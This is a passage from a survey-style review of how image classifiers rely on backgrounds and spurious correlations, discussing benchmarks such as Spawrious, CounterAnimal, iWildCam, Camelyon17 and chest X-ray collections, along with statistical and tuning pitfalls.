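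With no object pasted in, six representative models still named the removed object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, against 0.1% by chance. When the 35 models guessed wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, nearly nine times the number expected by chance. The 13.3% is well above the figures Sehwag and colleagues obtained with white patches, perhaps because a patch is itself a confusing cue. Inpainting could also reintroduce information about the removed object. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because it might fill the hole in a flower picture with an insect. Bersch and colleagues kept only backgrounds that passed visual inspection, which should catch a whole insect but might miss subtler traces.

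### Is the distance scale circular?

A scale built from classifiers might predict their errors only because it describes those classifiers. Bersch and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The eight tested models that had contributed to the scale fell by 15.4 points, but 21 models from unrelated families also fell, by 13.3 points. With one exception, models didn't decline much more on a scale made from their own weights than on scales made from other models' weights. The researchers also built a scale from three networks that had learned their features without labels, adding only a last layer trained on ImageNet classes. The average drop on this scale was 12.0 points.

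The decline in accuracy disappeared under other measures of distance. When classes were ranked by how similar their example pictures looked, accuracy fell and then rose to slightly above its starting value. Distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, also gave a U-shaped curve. The paper's subtitle, which says that recognition declines with "semantic distance", is therefore too broad. The decline appears when distance is measured using layers trained to tell ImageNet classes apart.

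Some decline on such a scale is expected, because a class's score comes from multiplying its weights by the image's features. If a background adds features typical of class $j$, it should raise the score of class $i$ roughly in proportion to $u_i \cdot u_j$, so the scores of nearby classes rise more than those of distant ones. The checks rule out each model merely being compared with itself, but they don't remove this built-in link. The size of the drop is still informative, since a network that ignored backgrounds would show no drop.

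### Objects found in patches but lost in the answer

A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and combines information from all of them into one answer. Bersch and colleagues tested one such model, ViT-B/16, on 75,000 recombined images and applied its final classification step to each of the 196 patches separately. In 14.1% of the images, at least 20 patches gave the right class but the model's overall answer was wrong. These cases made up about a third of its errors. The right class was nearly always among the model's top five answers, usually second.

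In these cases, the patches that supported the right class often formed a compact cluster, while those that supported the wrong one were more scattered. The researchers therefore swapped the top two answers when their scores were close, the runner-up's patches were more compact and the two classes were dissimilar. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they had chosen the thresholds on the same images. The unchanged rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

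However, such cases explain little of the decline with distance. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, the model recognised the object in few or no patches.

### Some pairings are much harder than others

A benchmark designer also has to decide which object goes on which background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether a pairing that is hard for some classifiers is also hard for others, using eight types of object, eight types of background and 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to give each type of object a different background, then tested this pairing on the other half with new photographs. Their average accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random pairings.

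To test whether pasting itself affected the classifiers, Li put each object back onto its own background. This is a stricter check than using a same-class background, because only the traces of editing should change. Six of the 20 test classifiers gained or lost more than eight correct answers out of 800, so Li left those six out of the main result.

Most of the drop came from a few combinations, above all aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Compared with a plain grey background, buildings lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points and clouds lowered it by 4. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Rarity can't fully explain the drop, because buildings appear in 37% of the source collection's pictures of aeroplanes, although the sea appears in only 2% of its pictures of trucks. Perhaps the classifiers' training images often showed aeroplanes in front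 of distant terminals but rarely in front of close-up walls. An average over all objects and backgrounds would hide these differences.

### Generated backgrounds for CLIP

Image generators can change a background without any cutting and pasting. In 2025, *Concept Regions Matter* introduced COVAR, a benchmark for CLIP made this way. An editing program took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and gave each picture 20 new backgrounds, such as deserts and living rooms, producing 33,000 images. A standard CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for a few classes, but it fell by more than 50 points for three.

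The paper argues that such drops are a poor measure of background reliance. Its method groups similar patches, hides one group at a time and records how much this weakens the picture's match with the predicted label. An error counts as background-driven if the most important regions lie mostly outside the object. By this measure, only 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven. Confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, was much more common. Across 18 versions of CLIP and related models, the share of background-driven errors ranged from 14% to 36%, and for most models it roughly doubled when the object was made smaller within the scene.

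These figures leave much of the drop unexplained. The standard model was wrong on about 48% of the edited images, and 15.6% of those errors is only 7 or 8 percentage points, far less than the drop of 23.8. The editing program may have altered the objects, and COVAR has no same-class baseline to show how much this matters. The method may also miss some effects of the background. If a forest leads the model to choose the wrong one of two similar apes, the face could still be the most important region for the answer, and the error would count as a confusion between classes. The 15.6% is therefore better read as the share of errors in which the background dominates, which may leave out errors to which it only contributes.

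### Context as legitimate evidence

All of these tests count a changed answer as a failure, but the background is often good evidence of what an object is. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue that not every frequent link between object and background is spurious. For example, many species of fungi grow only in certain conditions. When they cropped pictures of fungi to the specimen, the accuracy of a model trained on biological images fell from 18.6% to 13.6%, though some crops may have missed the specimen. Xiao and colleagues also note that a model may need the background when the object is blurred or distorted. The background misled their network on only about 3% of ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures.

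Janouskova and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off by letting a detector crop each picture to the object. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a vision-language model (SigLIP2):

| Test images | ConvNeXt | SigLIP2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | −0.1 | −5.0 |
| ImageNet classes strongly tied to their backgrounds | −4.9 | −17.1 |
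| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | +19.6 | +3.7 |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | +13.6 | −1.2 |

Cropping generally lowered accuracy where backgrounds were typical and often raised it where they weren't. But cropping also enlarges the object. Just cutting off the edges of the picture raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet by 11.8 points, so most of the gain there has little to do with removing misleading backgrounds. Some of the losses in the second row occurred because the detector missed the object.

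The effect of removing the scene around an object also varies between models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares two models that answer questions about images. Removing the scene raised object recognition from 62% to 71% in LLaVA but lowered it from 91% to 76% in InternVL.

People use context to recognise objects, but in two studies unhelpful backgrounds lowered their accuracy less than that of models. This comparison is relevant because people's use of context is sometimes offered as a defence of networks that use it. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) gave an ImageNet network the same scenes that earlier studies had shown to people, such as a hatchet in a forest or in a supermarket. An unsuitable scene lowered people's accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points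 and the network's by 27. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports that both people and models were less accurate on full scenes than on isolated objects, but the drop was smaller for people.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests a similar difference. With ImageNet merged into 127 broader classes, people identified 81.3% of isolated objects and AlexNet identified 75.3%. From backgrounds alone, people identified 18.4% and AlexNet 41.7%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair, because AlexNet had trained on 289,031 pictures with the object covered and the volunteers had not.

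A positive BG-gap isn't a fault in itself, since the background can help to identify an animal photographed at night. But when the object is in plain view, a network that changes its prediction because the background changed is much harder to defend, and the comparison with people suggests that networks do this too readily.

It is hard to tell when a classifier should rely on the background. Janouskova and colleagues classify both the whole picture and the crop, then choose the prediction with the higher confidence after adjusting for how clearly the detector found an object. This raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 82.4% to 83.4%. On artificial pictures of dogs whose backgrounds change between training and test, accuracy was 37.9% with the whole picture, 94.3% with the crop and 83.0% with the combination, so the combination still sometimes chose a confident prediction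 based on a misleading background.

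## Accuracy when backgrounds, places and hospitals change

Recombined images keep the object the same, but cutting and pasting can introduce errors. Unedited photographs avoid these errors, but other things usually change with the background, such as the animal's pose, the light or the mix of species. A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that a model relies on the background after a correlation shift than after a diversity shift, such as a move to a new camera site.

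### Spawrious: dogs on another breed's background

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated whole images with controlled backgrounds for *Spawrious* using Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Each description includes one of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador or corgi) and one of six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain or snow). Fur colour, pose and time of day vary. A second program captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded pictures whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". The collection has 152,064 images, divided equally among the four breeds.

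In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own background. In the easy version, bulldogs appear in the desert, dachshunds in the jungle, labradors on dirt and corgis in snow. This holds for 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a beach and are split equally among the four breeds. The test images swap the backgrounds between breeds, so that every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador in the desert. If the two parts of the training data are equally large, the correlation shift defined by Ye and colleagues is about 0.96, close to its maximum of 1.

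In the many-to-many tasks, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the easy version, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt and in the jungle, and labradors and corgis in snow and on the beach. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test images. A classifier that used the background to choose the pair, and the dog to choose the breed within it, would get every training image right and every test image wrong. In the one-to-one tasks, by contrast, the beach images in the training data can only be classified by looking at the dog.

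The table gives the accuracy (%) of pretrained networks fine-tuned with ERM. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Network | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2 | 69.9 | 65.7 | 72.5 | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 |

Accuracy was 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. The errors also reflected those backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one task, the networks most often mistook dachshunds in snow for labradors, which had mostly appeared in snow during training.

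Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by testing combinations on an ordinary ERM classifier, and they give no theoretical reason for the differences. The differences among the three many-to-many tasks are especially puzzling. ERM pools the two parts of the training data, and once pooled, all three tasks have the same pairs of breeds and equally strong links between breeds and backgrounds. They differ only in the choice of backgrounds, yet the ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 53% to 84%. The strength of a correlation is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Some backgrounds may be easier to learn than others, or Stable Diffusion may draw some breeds less clearly in some places. The high accuracy on training backgrounds can't rule out the second explanation, because those images never show the test pairings.

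### CounterAnimal: real animals in less usual surroundings

Real photographs of animals in unusual places are harder to collect. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes. They removed poor photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs without further training and kept the classes for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. In each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the hard group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

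That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The next table shows overall accuracy for several CLIP models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. B, L and bigG stand for increasingly large vision transformers.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
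|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

The first row overstates the problem because Wang and colleagues chose the groups based on that model's own failures. But the other 20 CLIP models they list also did worse on the hard group, by 9.4 to 24.2 points, so the difficulty isn't specific to one model.

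Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. This is true when robustness is measured by the drop in percentage points, but not when it is measured by the relative increase in errors. The error rate rose from 32.9% to 63.1% for the model in the first row and from 10.7% to 20.1% for the model in the last row, a factor of about 1.9 in both cases.

Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models did, which reverses the usual result. The reversal is probably partly due to how the test cases were selected. CounterAnimal contains cases that were hard for a CLIP model, while many older tests contain cases that were hard for ImageNet networks, and CLIP looks better on those. The researchers biased CounterAnimal deliberately to expose CLIP's weaknesses, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds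 in general.

The backgrounds may not even cause the drop. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and one in water is usually standing, so the pose changes with the background. *Concept Regions Matter* tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal with its method of hiding groups of patches. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but similar shares of those errors were background-driven (6.2% and 7.3%). By that count, background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Confusions between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, were much more common. As with the paper's own benchmark, the true share of background-driven errors may be larger. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gaps.

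CounterAnimal has no training set of its own, and nobody has counted how often each animal appears on each background in CLIP's training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) therefore adapts it into a test with a known correlation between animal and background. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on photographs in which each animal appears on only one background. The test set contains the opposite combinations of animal and background, and some held-out photographs of the combinations used in training. This design controls which background the classifier sees with each animal during training, though the animals' poses may still change with the background.

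### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Beery and colleagues built their 2018 collection, now often called Terra Incognita, to test classifiers at locations absent from their training data. The pictures came from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest, triggered by heat or motion. The researchers used images from ten sites for training, nine others for testing and one more for validation. For comparison, they also tested on photographs taken at the training sites on other days. By keeping to one region, they kept the species largely the same while the backgrounds changed.

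A pretrained network misclassified 19.1% of animals at sites in its training data and 41.0% at new sites. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 21.9 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The box contains little scenery, so much of the remaining gap must have other causes, such as different lighting, distances and camera angles.

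Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. A larger successor, iWildCam, is part of WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes. According to *WILDS* (2020), iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 classes, including "empty". The training photographs come from 243 cameras, and those in the main test come from 48 others.

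The usual score on iWildCam is macro F1. For each species, let $P$ be the share of the model's answers naming that species that are correct, and $R$ the share of the species' photographs that the model finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average over all species in the test set, so that a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. In *WILDS*, a ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 47.0 on known cameras and 31.0 on new ones (out of 100). Its plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Rare species therefore seem to account for much of the loss, although the two test sets also contain different species and different shares of empty pictures.

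Later networks score higher but still lose accuracy at new sites. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a large CLIP model, which scored 55.6 on known cameras and 43.5 on new ones. *WildIng* (2026) uses Terra Incognita to test a much larger change of location, between the American Southwest and the African savanna. Landscape, cameras and species all change together, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the background.

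### Whether a fixed background can be a shortcut

Luo and colleagues argue that no background shortcut exists in camera-trap tests. Each camera photographs several species against the same background, so the background can't help tell those species apart. Training should therefore teach the network to ignore it. On this view, the network does worse at a new site because it has learned to ignore only the backgrounds it has seen.

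The argument depends on how often each species visits each site. Let $y$ be the species, $o$ the animal's appearance and $d$ the camera, which the network can recognise from the background. If a species looks the same at every site, then

$$P(y \mid o, d) \propto P(o \mid y)\,P(y \mid d)$$

The background helps predict the label whenever $P(y \mid d)$ differs between cameras. Suppose that 90% of the animals at one camera are coyotes and 10% are bobcats, with the shares reversed at a second camera. Even if the animal is only a blur in the dark, a network can then be right 90% of the time by identifying the camera from a rock in the background and predicting the more common species there. The same problem arises with cows on grass, and the geometric and statistical skews described earlier apply even when the animal is clearly visible.

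Species frequencies differ between real sites. Beery and colleagues describe the distribution at each location as "different and peculiar". They also found that the overall mix of species was similar at known and new sites, so the overall mix can't explain the drop, but individual sites are still linked to particular species. *WILDS* suggests that such links encourage models to associate particular species with particular locations.

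Gao and colleagues explain why the problem persists even with many photographs. The number of trees in a camera's view is generally unrelated to species, but with few cameras it will correlate with some species by chance. Even unlimited photographs from the same cameras won't remove this correlation, because each camera adds only one background. The number of independent observations here is therefore closer to the number of sites than to the number of images.

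Ye and colleagues found mainly diversity shift in Terra Incognita. This doesn't necessarily support Luo and colleagues, because Ye and colleagues' measure of correlation shift covers only backgrounds that occur in both training and test data. A rock that appears only at a training site counts towards diversity shift, even if it predicted coyotes perfectly. The measurement therefore doesn't show whether using the rock helped the network fit the training data.

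Gao and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by cutting animals out of the iWildCam training photographs and pasting them onto scenes from other cameras. Pasting onto any scene raised macro F1 at new cameras from 30.2 to 34.7. Using only scenes from cameras that had also recorded the species raised it to 36.5. The first gain would be expected if the network had tied species to sites, but showing each animal in more varied surroundings could also help by itself. The second gain suggests that habitat is useful for identifying species, since an African elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest.

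Luo and colleagues are right that a drop in accuracy at a new site doesn't measure background reliance alone, but the claim that no shortcut exists is too strong. The drop comes from learned links between sites and species as well as from unfamiliar scenery, light and camera angles, and the published scores don't separate these causes.

ObjectNet has a similar problem because its pictures show familiar objects in unusual positions as well as unusual settings. *WILDS* cites it as evidence about rotation and viewpoint, not backgrounds. The cropping tests by Janouskova and colleagues showed that object size matters too. A low score on ObjectNet shows that a classifier is fragile, but gives little indication of how much the background contributes.

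### Hospitals as backgrounds

Differences in hospitals' equipment and routine leave traces in their images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that radiograph classifiers for COVID-19 used cues to the source hospital. Such cues are most useful when the positive images come from one hospital and the negative ones from another, because the hospital then indicates the diagnosis. Testing on held-out images from the same sources can't reveal that a classifier relies on these cues.

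The Camelyon17 data in WILDS test how well a network performs at a new hospital. Each image is a patch of lymph-node tissue, 96 pixels wide, and the task is to decide whether it contains breast-cancer tumour. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The patches come from five hospitals, three of which supply the training data. In *WILDS*, a network trained with ERM correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a different hospital.

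The main suspected cause is colour. Laboratories dye tissue before examining it under a microscope, and the shade varies between hospitals. Gao and colleagues report that in the training set the shade also correlates with the label. They tested its effect by randomly changing the dye colours during training while leaving the cell shapes unchanged. Accuracy at the new hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the other methods they tried. Most of the original failure therefore seems to come from colour, not from differences between the patients. But random colours both break the link between shade and tumour and prepare the network for shades that weren't in the original training images. The result doesn't show how much each effect contributes, which is the same difficulty as with the pasted animals.

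CLIP depended less on the colour changes. Fine-tuned without them, it scored 99.5% at the training hospitals and 96.0% at the new one. Adding them raised its score at the new hospital to 97.1%.

A spurious cue can also mislead a classifier when the hospital stays the same. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied photographs of skin lesions in which coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. If both classes were equally common, a lesion with a bandage would be benign 99% of the time. A pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these photographs averaged 71.6% accuracy over the four combinations of diagnosis and bandage, but recognised only 33.5% of malignant lesions with a bandage.

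To test whether bandages caused these errors, Ahsan and colleagues trained a second, small network to split the classifier's internal features into many narrower ones. They set to zero the 1% that responded most consistently to bandages, using 25 labelled examples from each group to choose them, and left the classifier unchanged. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 74.9%. This is good evidence that the bandages had caused most of the errors and that the network could recognise malignant lesions without them. AlexNet, an older network, improved only from 38.6% to 52.8%, perhaps because its features for bandages and lesions were harder to separate.

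### How precise a group's accuracy is

Unusual combinations are rare, so test groups are often small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent images, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 50 images and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 50} \approx 0.061$, or about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 87%. If a new method scores 80% instead of 75% on a group of this size, the improvement may be due to chance, because it amounts to only two or three images.

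Ahsan and colleagues used 100 test images per group, so the standard error for the 33.5% is 4.7 points. The smaller uncertainty they report, 1.5 points, is the spread between three training runs tested on the same 100 images, so it includes variation from training but not from the choice of test images. The improvement to 74.9% is far too large to be due to chance, but many published differences between methods are small enough that they could be.

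The same calculation suggests that some classes in CounterAnimal may have been included by chance. A class has on average about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs, so at accuracies near 50% the difference in accuracy between the two groups has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the 5-point threshold for including a class. But chance inclusion can't explain an average drop of 10 to 20 points in models that weren't used to select the classes.

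The formula is too optimistic when the images aren't independent. Wildlife cameras, for example, shoot in bursts that often show the same animal. When a model is tested in new places, the number of places matters as well. Camelyon17 tests on a single unseen hospital, so adding more patches from it can't show how accuracy would vary at others. In *WILDS*, the same iWildCam models scored 37.4 on one randomly chosen set of 32 unseen cameras and 31.0 on another set of 48. The 16-point drop from known to unseen cameras is larger than this difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

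Macro F1 adds a further complication because it gives a species with only a few photographs as much weight as one with thousands. To estimate uncertainty on iWildCam, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) calculates an interval for each species and combines the intervals. It avoids the common method of drawing new test sets at random from the existing one, because some draws would omit rare species and bias the score.

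### Why the validation images can decide the ranking

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and researchers choose them by accuracy on validation images. If these come from the training places, settings that make good use of the background tend to look best. If they come from the changed conditions, the researchers learn something about the test in advance. The following invented numbers show how this can reverse a ranking:

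| Method and setting | Accuracy, training conditions | Accuracy, changed conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM, setting 1 | 97% | 62% |
| ERM, setting 2 | 96% | 65% |
| Method with a penalty, weak | 98% | 60% |
| Method with a penalty, strong | 93% | 75% |

When models are chosen by the first column, ERM scores 62% in the changed conditions and the other method scores 60%. When they are chosen from the same set by the second column, ERM scores 65% and the other method scores 75%.

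*WILDS* compared the two ways of choosing settings for ERM on real data. On Camelyon17, validating on another unseen hospital instead of the training hospitals raised accuracy at the test hospital from 65.8% to 70.3% and lowered it at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. On iWildCam, accuracy at new cameras rose by only 1.2 points. Both gains are within the variation between training runs, so the choice may have little effect on a single method. It should matter more for methods with a penalty, because the penalty's strength determines how much they differ from ERM.

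DomainBed, a suite of seven existing datasets assembled by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, made this issue prominent. According to Lynch and colleagues, its main result is that ERM did about as well on average as methods designed for new conditions when all were tuned with equal care. Earlier claims of progress may therefore have depended partly on unequal tuning.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of shift. On Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues followed nearly the same tuning procedure and found that CORAL, which makes the features from different training environments statistically similar, beat ERM by 7.3 points with a ResNet-50. On Terra Incognita, Ye and colleagues found CORAL 4.3 points behind ERM, and only one of the 15 alternatives they tested had a higher average than ERM's 42.6%. Both papers chose settings using images from the training environments, so the validation data can't explain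 this reversal. The kind of shift is a likelier reason, although differences in the networks and tuning may also have contributed.

Other comparisons by Ye and colleagues are less clear. They chose models using validation images from the training conditions for three of their four diversity-shift datasets, but from changed conditions for all three correlation-shift datasets. Some of the differences they attribute to the kind of shift could therefore come from the choice of validation images.

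Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found similar disagreement even among benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, and the best methods on one did poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For a new hospital or camera site, that means a benchmark that tests on several unseen sites and whose validation images are no closer to the test conditions than those the developer will have.

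## Whether more training data reduces reliance on backgrounds

Collecting more pictures removes accidental correlations between objects and backgrounds, but a systematic correlation can be as strong in a million pictures as in a thousand. Experiments on the amount of training data have given mixed results. Whether the added pictures included minority examples, which show an object against an unusual background, helps explain most of these results.

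### Four times as many pictures from the same source

To test the effect of dataset size, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9, or roughly 11,000 to 180,000 images. More data raised accuracy on all the test sets, but the BG-gap, the drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds, stayed almost the same.

Two other networks in the paper differ more. Both learned the nine classes, one from ImageNet-9 itself and the other from about four times as many pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

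| Test images | About 45,000 training pictures | About 180,000 training pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Background from the same class | 73.8 | 89.9 |
| Background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 |
| BG-gap (points) | 20.2 | 14.3 |
| Black silhouette in place of the object | 42.2 | 55.8 |
| Black rectangle in place of the object | 32.9 | 34.0 |

The gap is 5.9 points narrower with the larger set, which Xiao and colleagues call a slight decrease. The first experiment probably isolates the effect of size better, because it drew all its training sets from one collection. Its lower learning rate, which the smallest sets needed, may explain part of the difference.

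The extra training images still reduced errors on random backgrounds from 46% to 24%. Accuracy rose by 13.6 points when the object's outline was visible but by only 1.1 points when a rectangle hid it, so the network had apparently learned to use shape better.

A stable gap is what we'd expect if the larger sets contained the same share of minority examples. In the toy model of cows and camels, the background weight levels off at a value that depends on the share $p$ of majority examples, not on their number. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, prove a related result for a small non-linear network. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the core and spurious signals. Gradient descent quickly learns the spurious feature, and at first hardly learns the core feature, if

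$$\beta_c^3 < (2p-1)\,\beta_s^3$$

With $p = 0.95$, this holds whenever the core signal is less than about 97% as strong as the spurious one, but with $p = 0.6$ the threshold falls to about 58%. The condition doesn't depend on the number of images, so doubling a collection in the same proportions doesn't affect it. This is a plausible explanation for the stable gap in ImageNet-9, but it is untested because nobody has counted the dataset's minority examples.

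Xiao and colleagues also tried finer classes, since telling similar animals apart might force a network to rely on the animal. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a much smaller gap, 6.0 points, which neither finer classes nor dataset size seemed to explain.

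### Better results from less data

If the share of minority examples matters, discarding majority examples should help even though it shrinks the training set. Sagawa and colleagues did this by randomly cutting every group to the size of the smallest one. This left about 5,500 CelebA portraits and 224 Waterbirds images, under 5% of each training set.

A large network trained on the CelebA subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the portraits with reweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. On Waterbirds, large models trained on the subset also roughly matched or beat the best small model trained on everything. The subsets kept every image from the rarest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, but gave the models far fewer majority images to fit.

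Discarding data usually lowers average accuracy, however. Deng and colleagues tried to avoid this with progressive data expansion. The network first trains on the balanced subset and then receives the remaining images a few at a time, in steps of ten on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
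|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM on all images | 70.0 | 97.1 | 45.0 | 94.8 |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
| Progressive expansion | 90.3 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 92.0 |

The order in which images are added during training matters, as well as their number. On artificial data with 98% majority examples, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Starting with a balanced subset and then adding the rest of the data at once raised this to 74.2%, and adding the rest gradually raised it to 93.0%.

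Deng and colleagues credit momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps moving the weights in the direction they took during the balanced stage. On Waterbirds, accuracy soon declined when they reset the momentum after that stage. But on the artificial data, the same reset lowered the gradual method's accuracy by only half a point, so momentum can't be the whole explanation.

The method keeps the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, and that version may predate the last training images added, so these results don't show that the network benefits from the full dataset. Balanced subsampling and progressive expansion also require someone to label the background, or other spurious feature, of every training image.

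### When a second hospital does harm

Added images can also introduce a spurious feature that the original ones lacked. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They trained networks to detect one of nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", first on one hospital's images and then on those plus a second hospital's. They tested every network on unseen images from both hospitals, which should have favoured training on both. Worst-group accuracy was the lowest of the four accuracies for X-rays with and without the label at each hospital.

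Adding a second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 tasks (43%). Each collection was the added one in 27 tasks, which paired three starting collections with nine labels. The last column shows the results after the researchers balanced the combined set by discarding X-rays without the label from the hospital where it was rarer, until the label was equally common at both.

| Added collection | Share of tasks with lower worst-group accuracy | The same, after balancing |
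|---|---:|---:|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |

A network trained on images from a single hospital can't use the hospital as a cue, because it is the same for every image. Combining images from two hospitals makes the cue available if a disease is more common at one of them. For example, edema appears in 26.0% of CheXpert's images and 1.2% of PadChest's, so about 98% of the edema images in a combined set would come from CheXpert.

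Networks can also identify the source of an X-ray from an 8 by 8 pixel square at its centre, which was enough to separate CheXpert and MIMIC from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on images where guessing from the hospital would give the right answer and fell where it would give the wrong one.

Part of the harm may come simply from adding many healthy X-rays, which could make a network less likely to diagnose disease at any hospital. NIH and PadChest have fewer diseased patients than the other two collections. Balancing would help under either explanation, because it discards healthy X-rays. The study's worst-group accuracies were also low from the start, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, so many of these networks already missed most cases in at least one group.

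The extra images themselves did have some value. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined set to the size of the original one, adding the second hospital's images did harm in 51% of cases instead of 43%. Balancing also discards images, which may be why it didn't always help. It improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but only 33 of those results beat training on a single hospital. It lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped.

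The second hospital's data included minority examples, such as PadChest patients with edema, but it also introduced the correlation that these examples contradict. These examples were unnecessary when the network was trained at one hospital.

### Amount and diversity

Robot control is an unusually clear example of a large dataset with little variety in its parts. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings gathered independently in many settings. When three such models were told to put a spoon on a towel, they instead picked up a Coke can, which is a task from a different part of the collection. The models seem to have responded to the scene and ignored the instruction.

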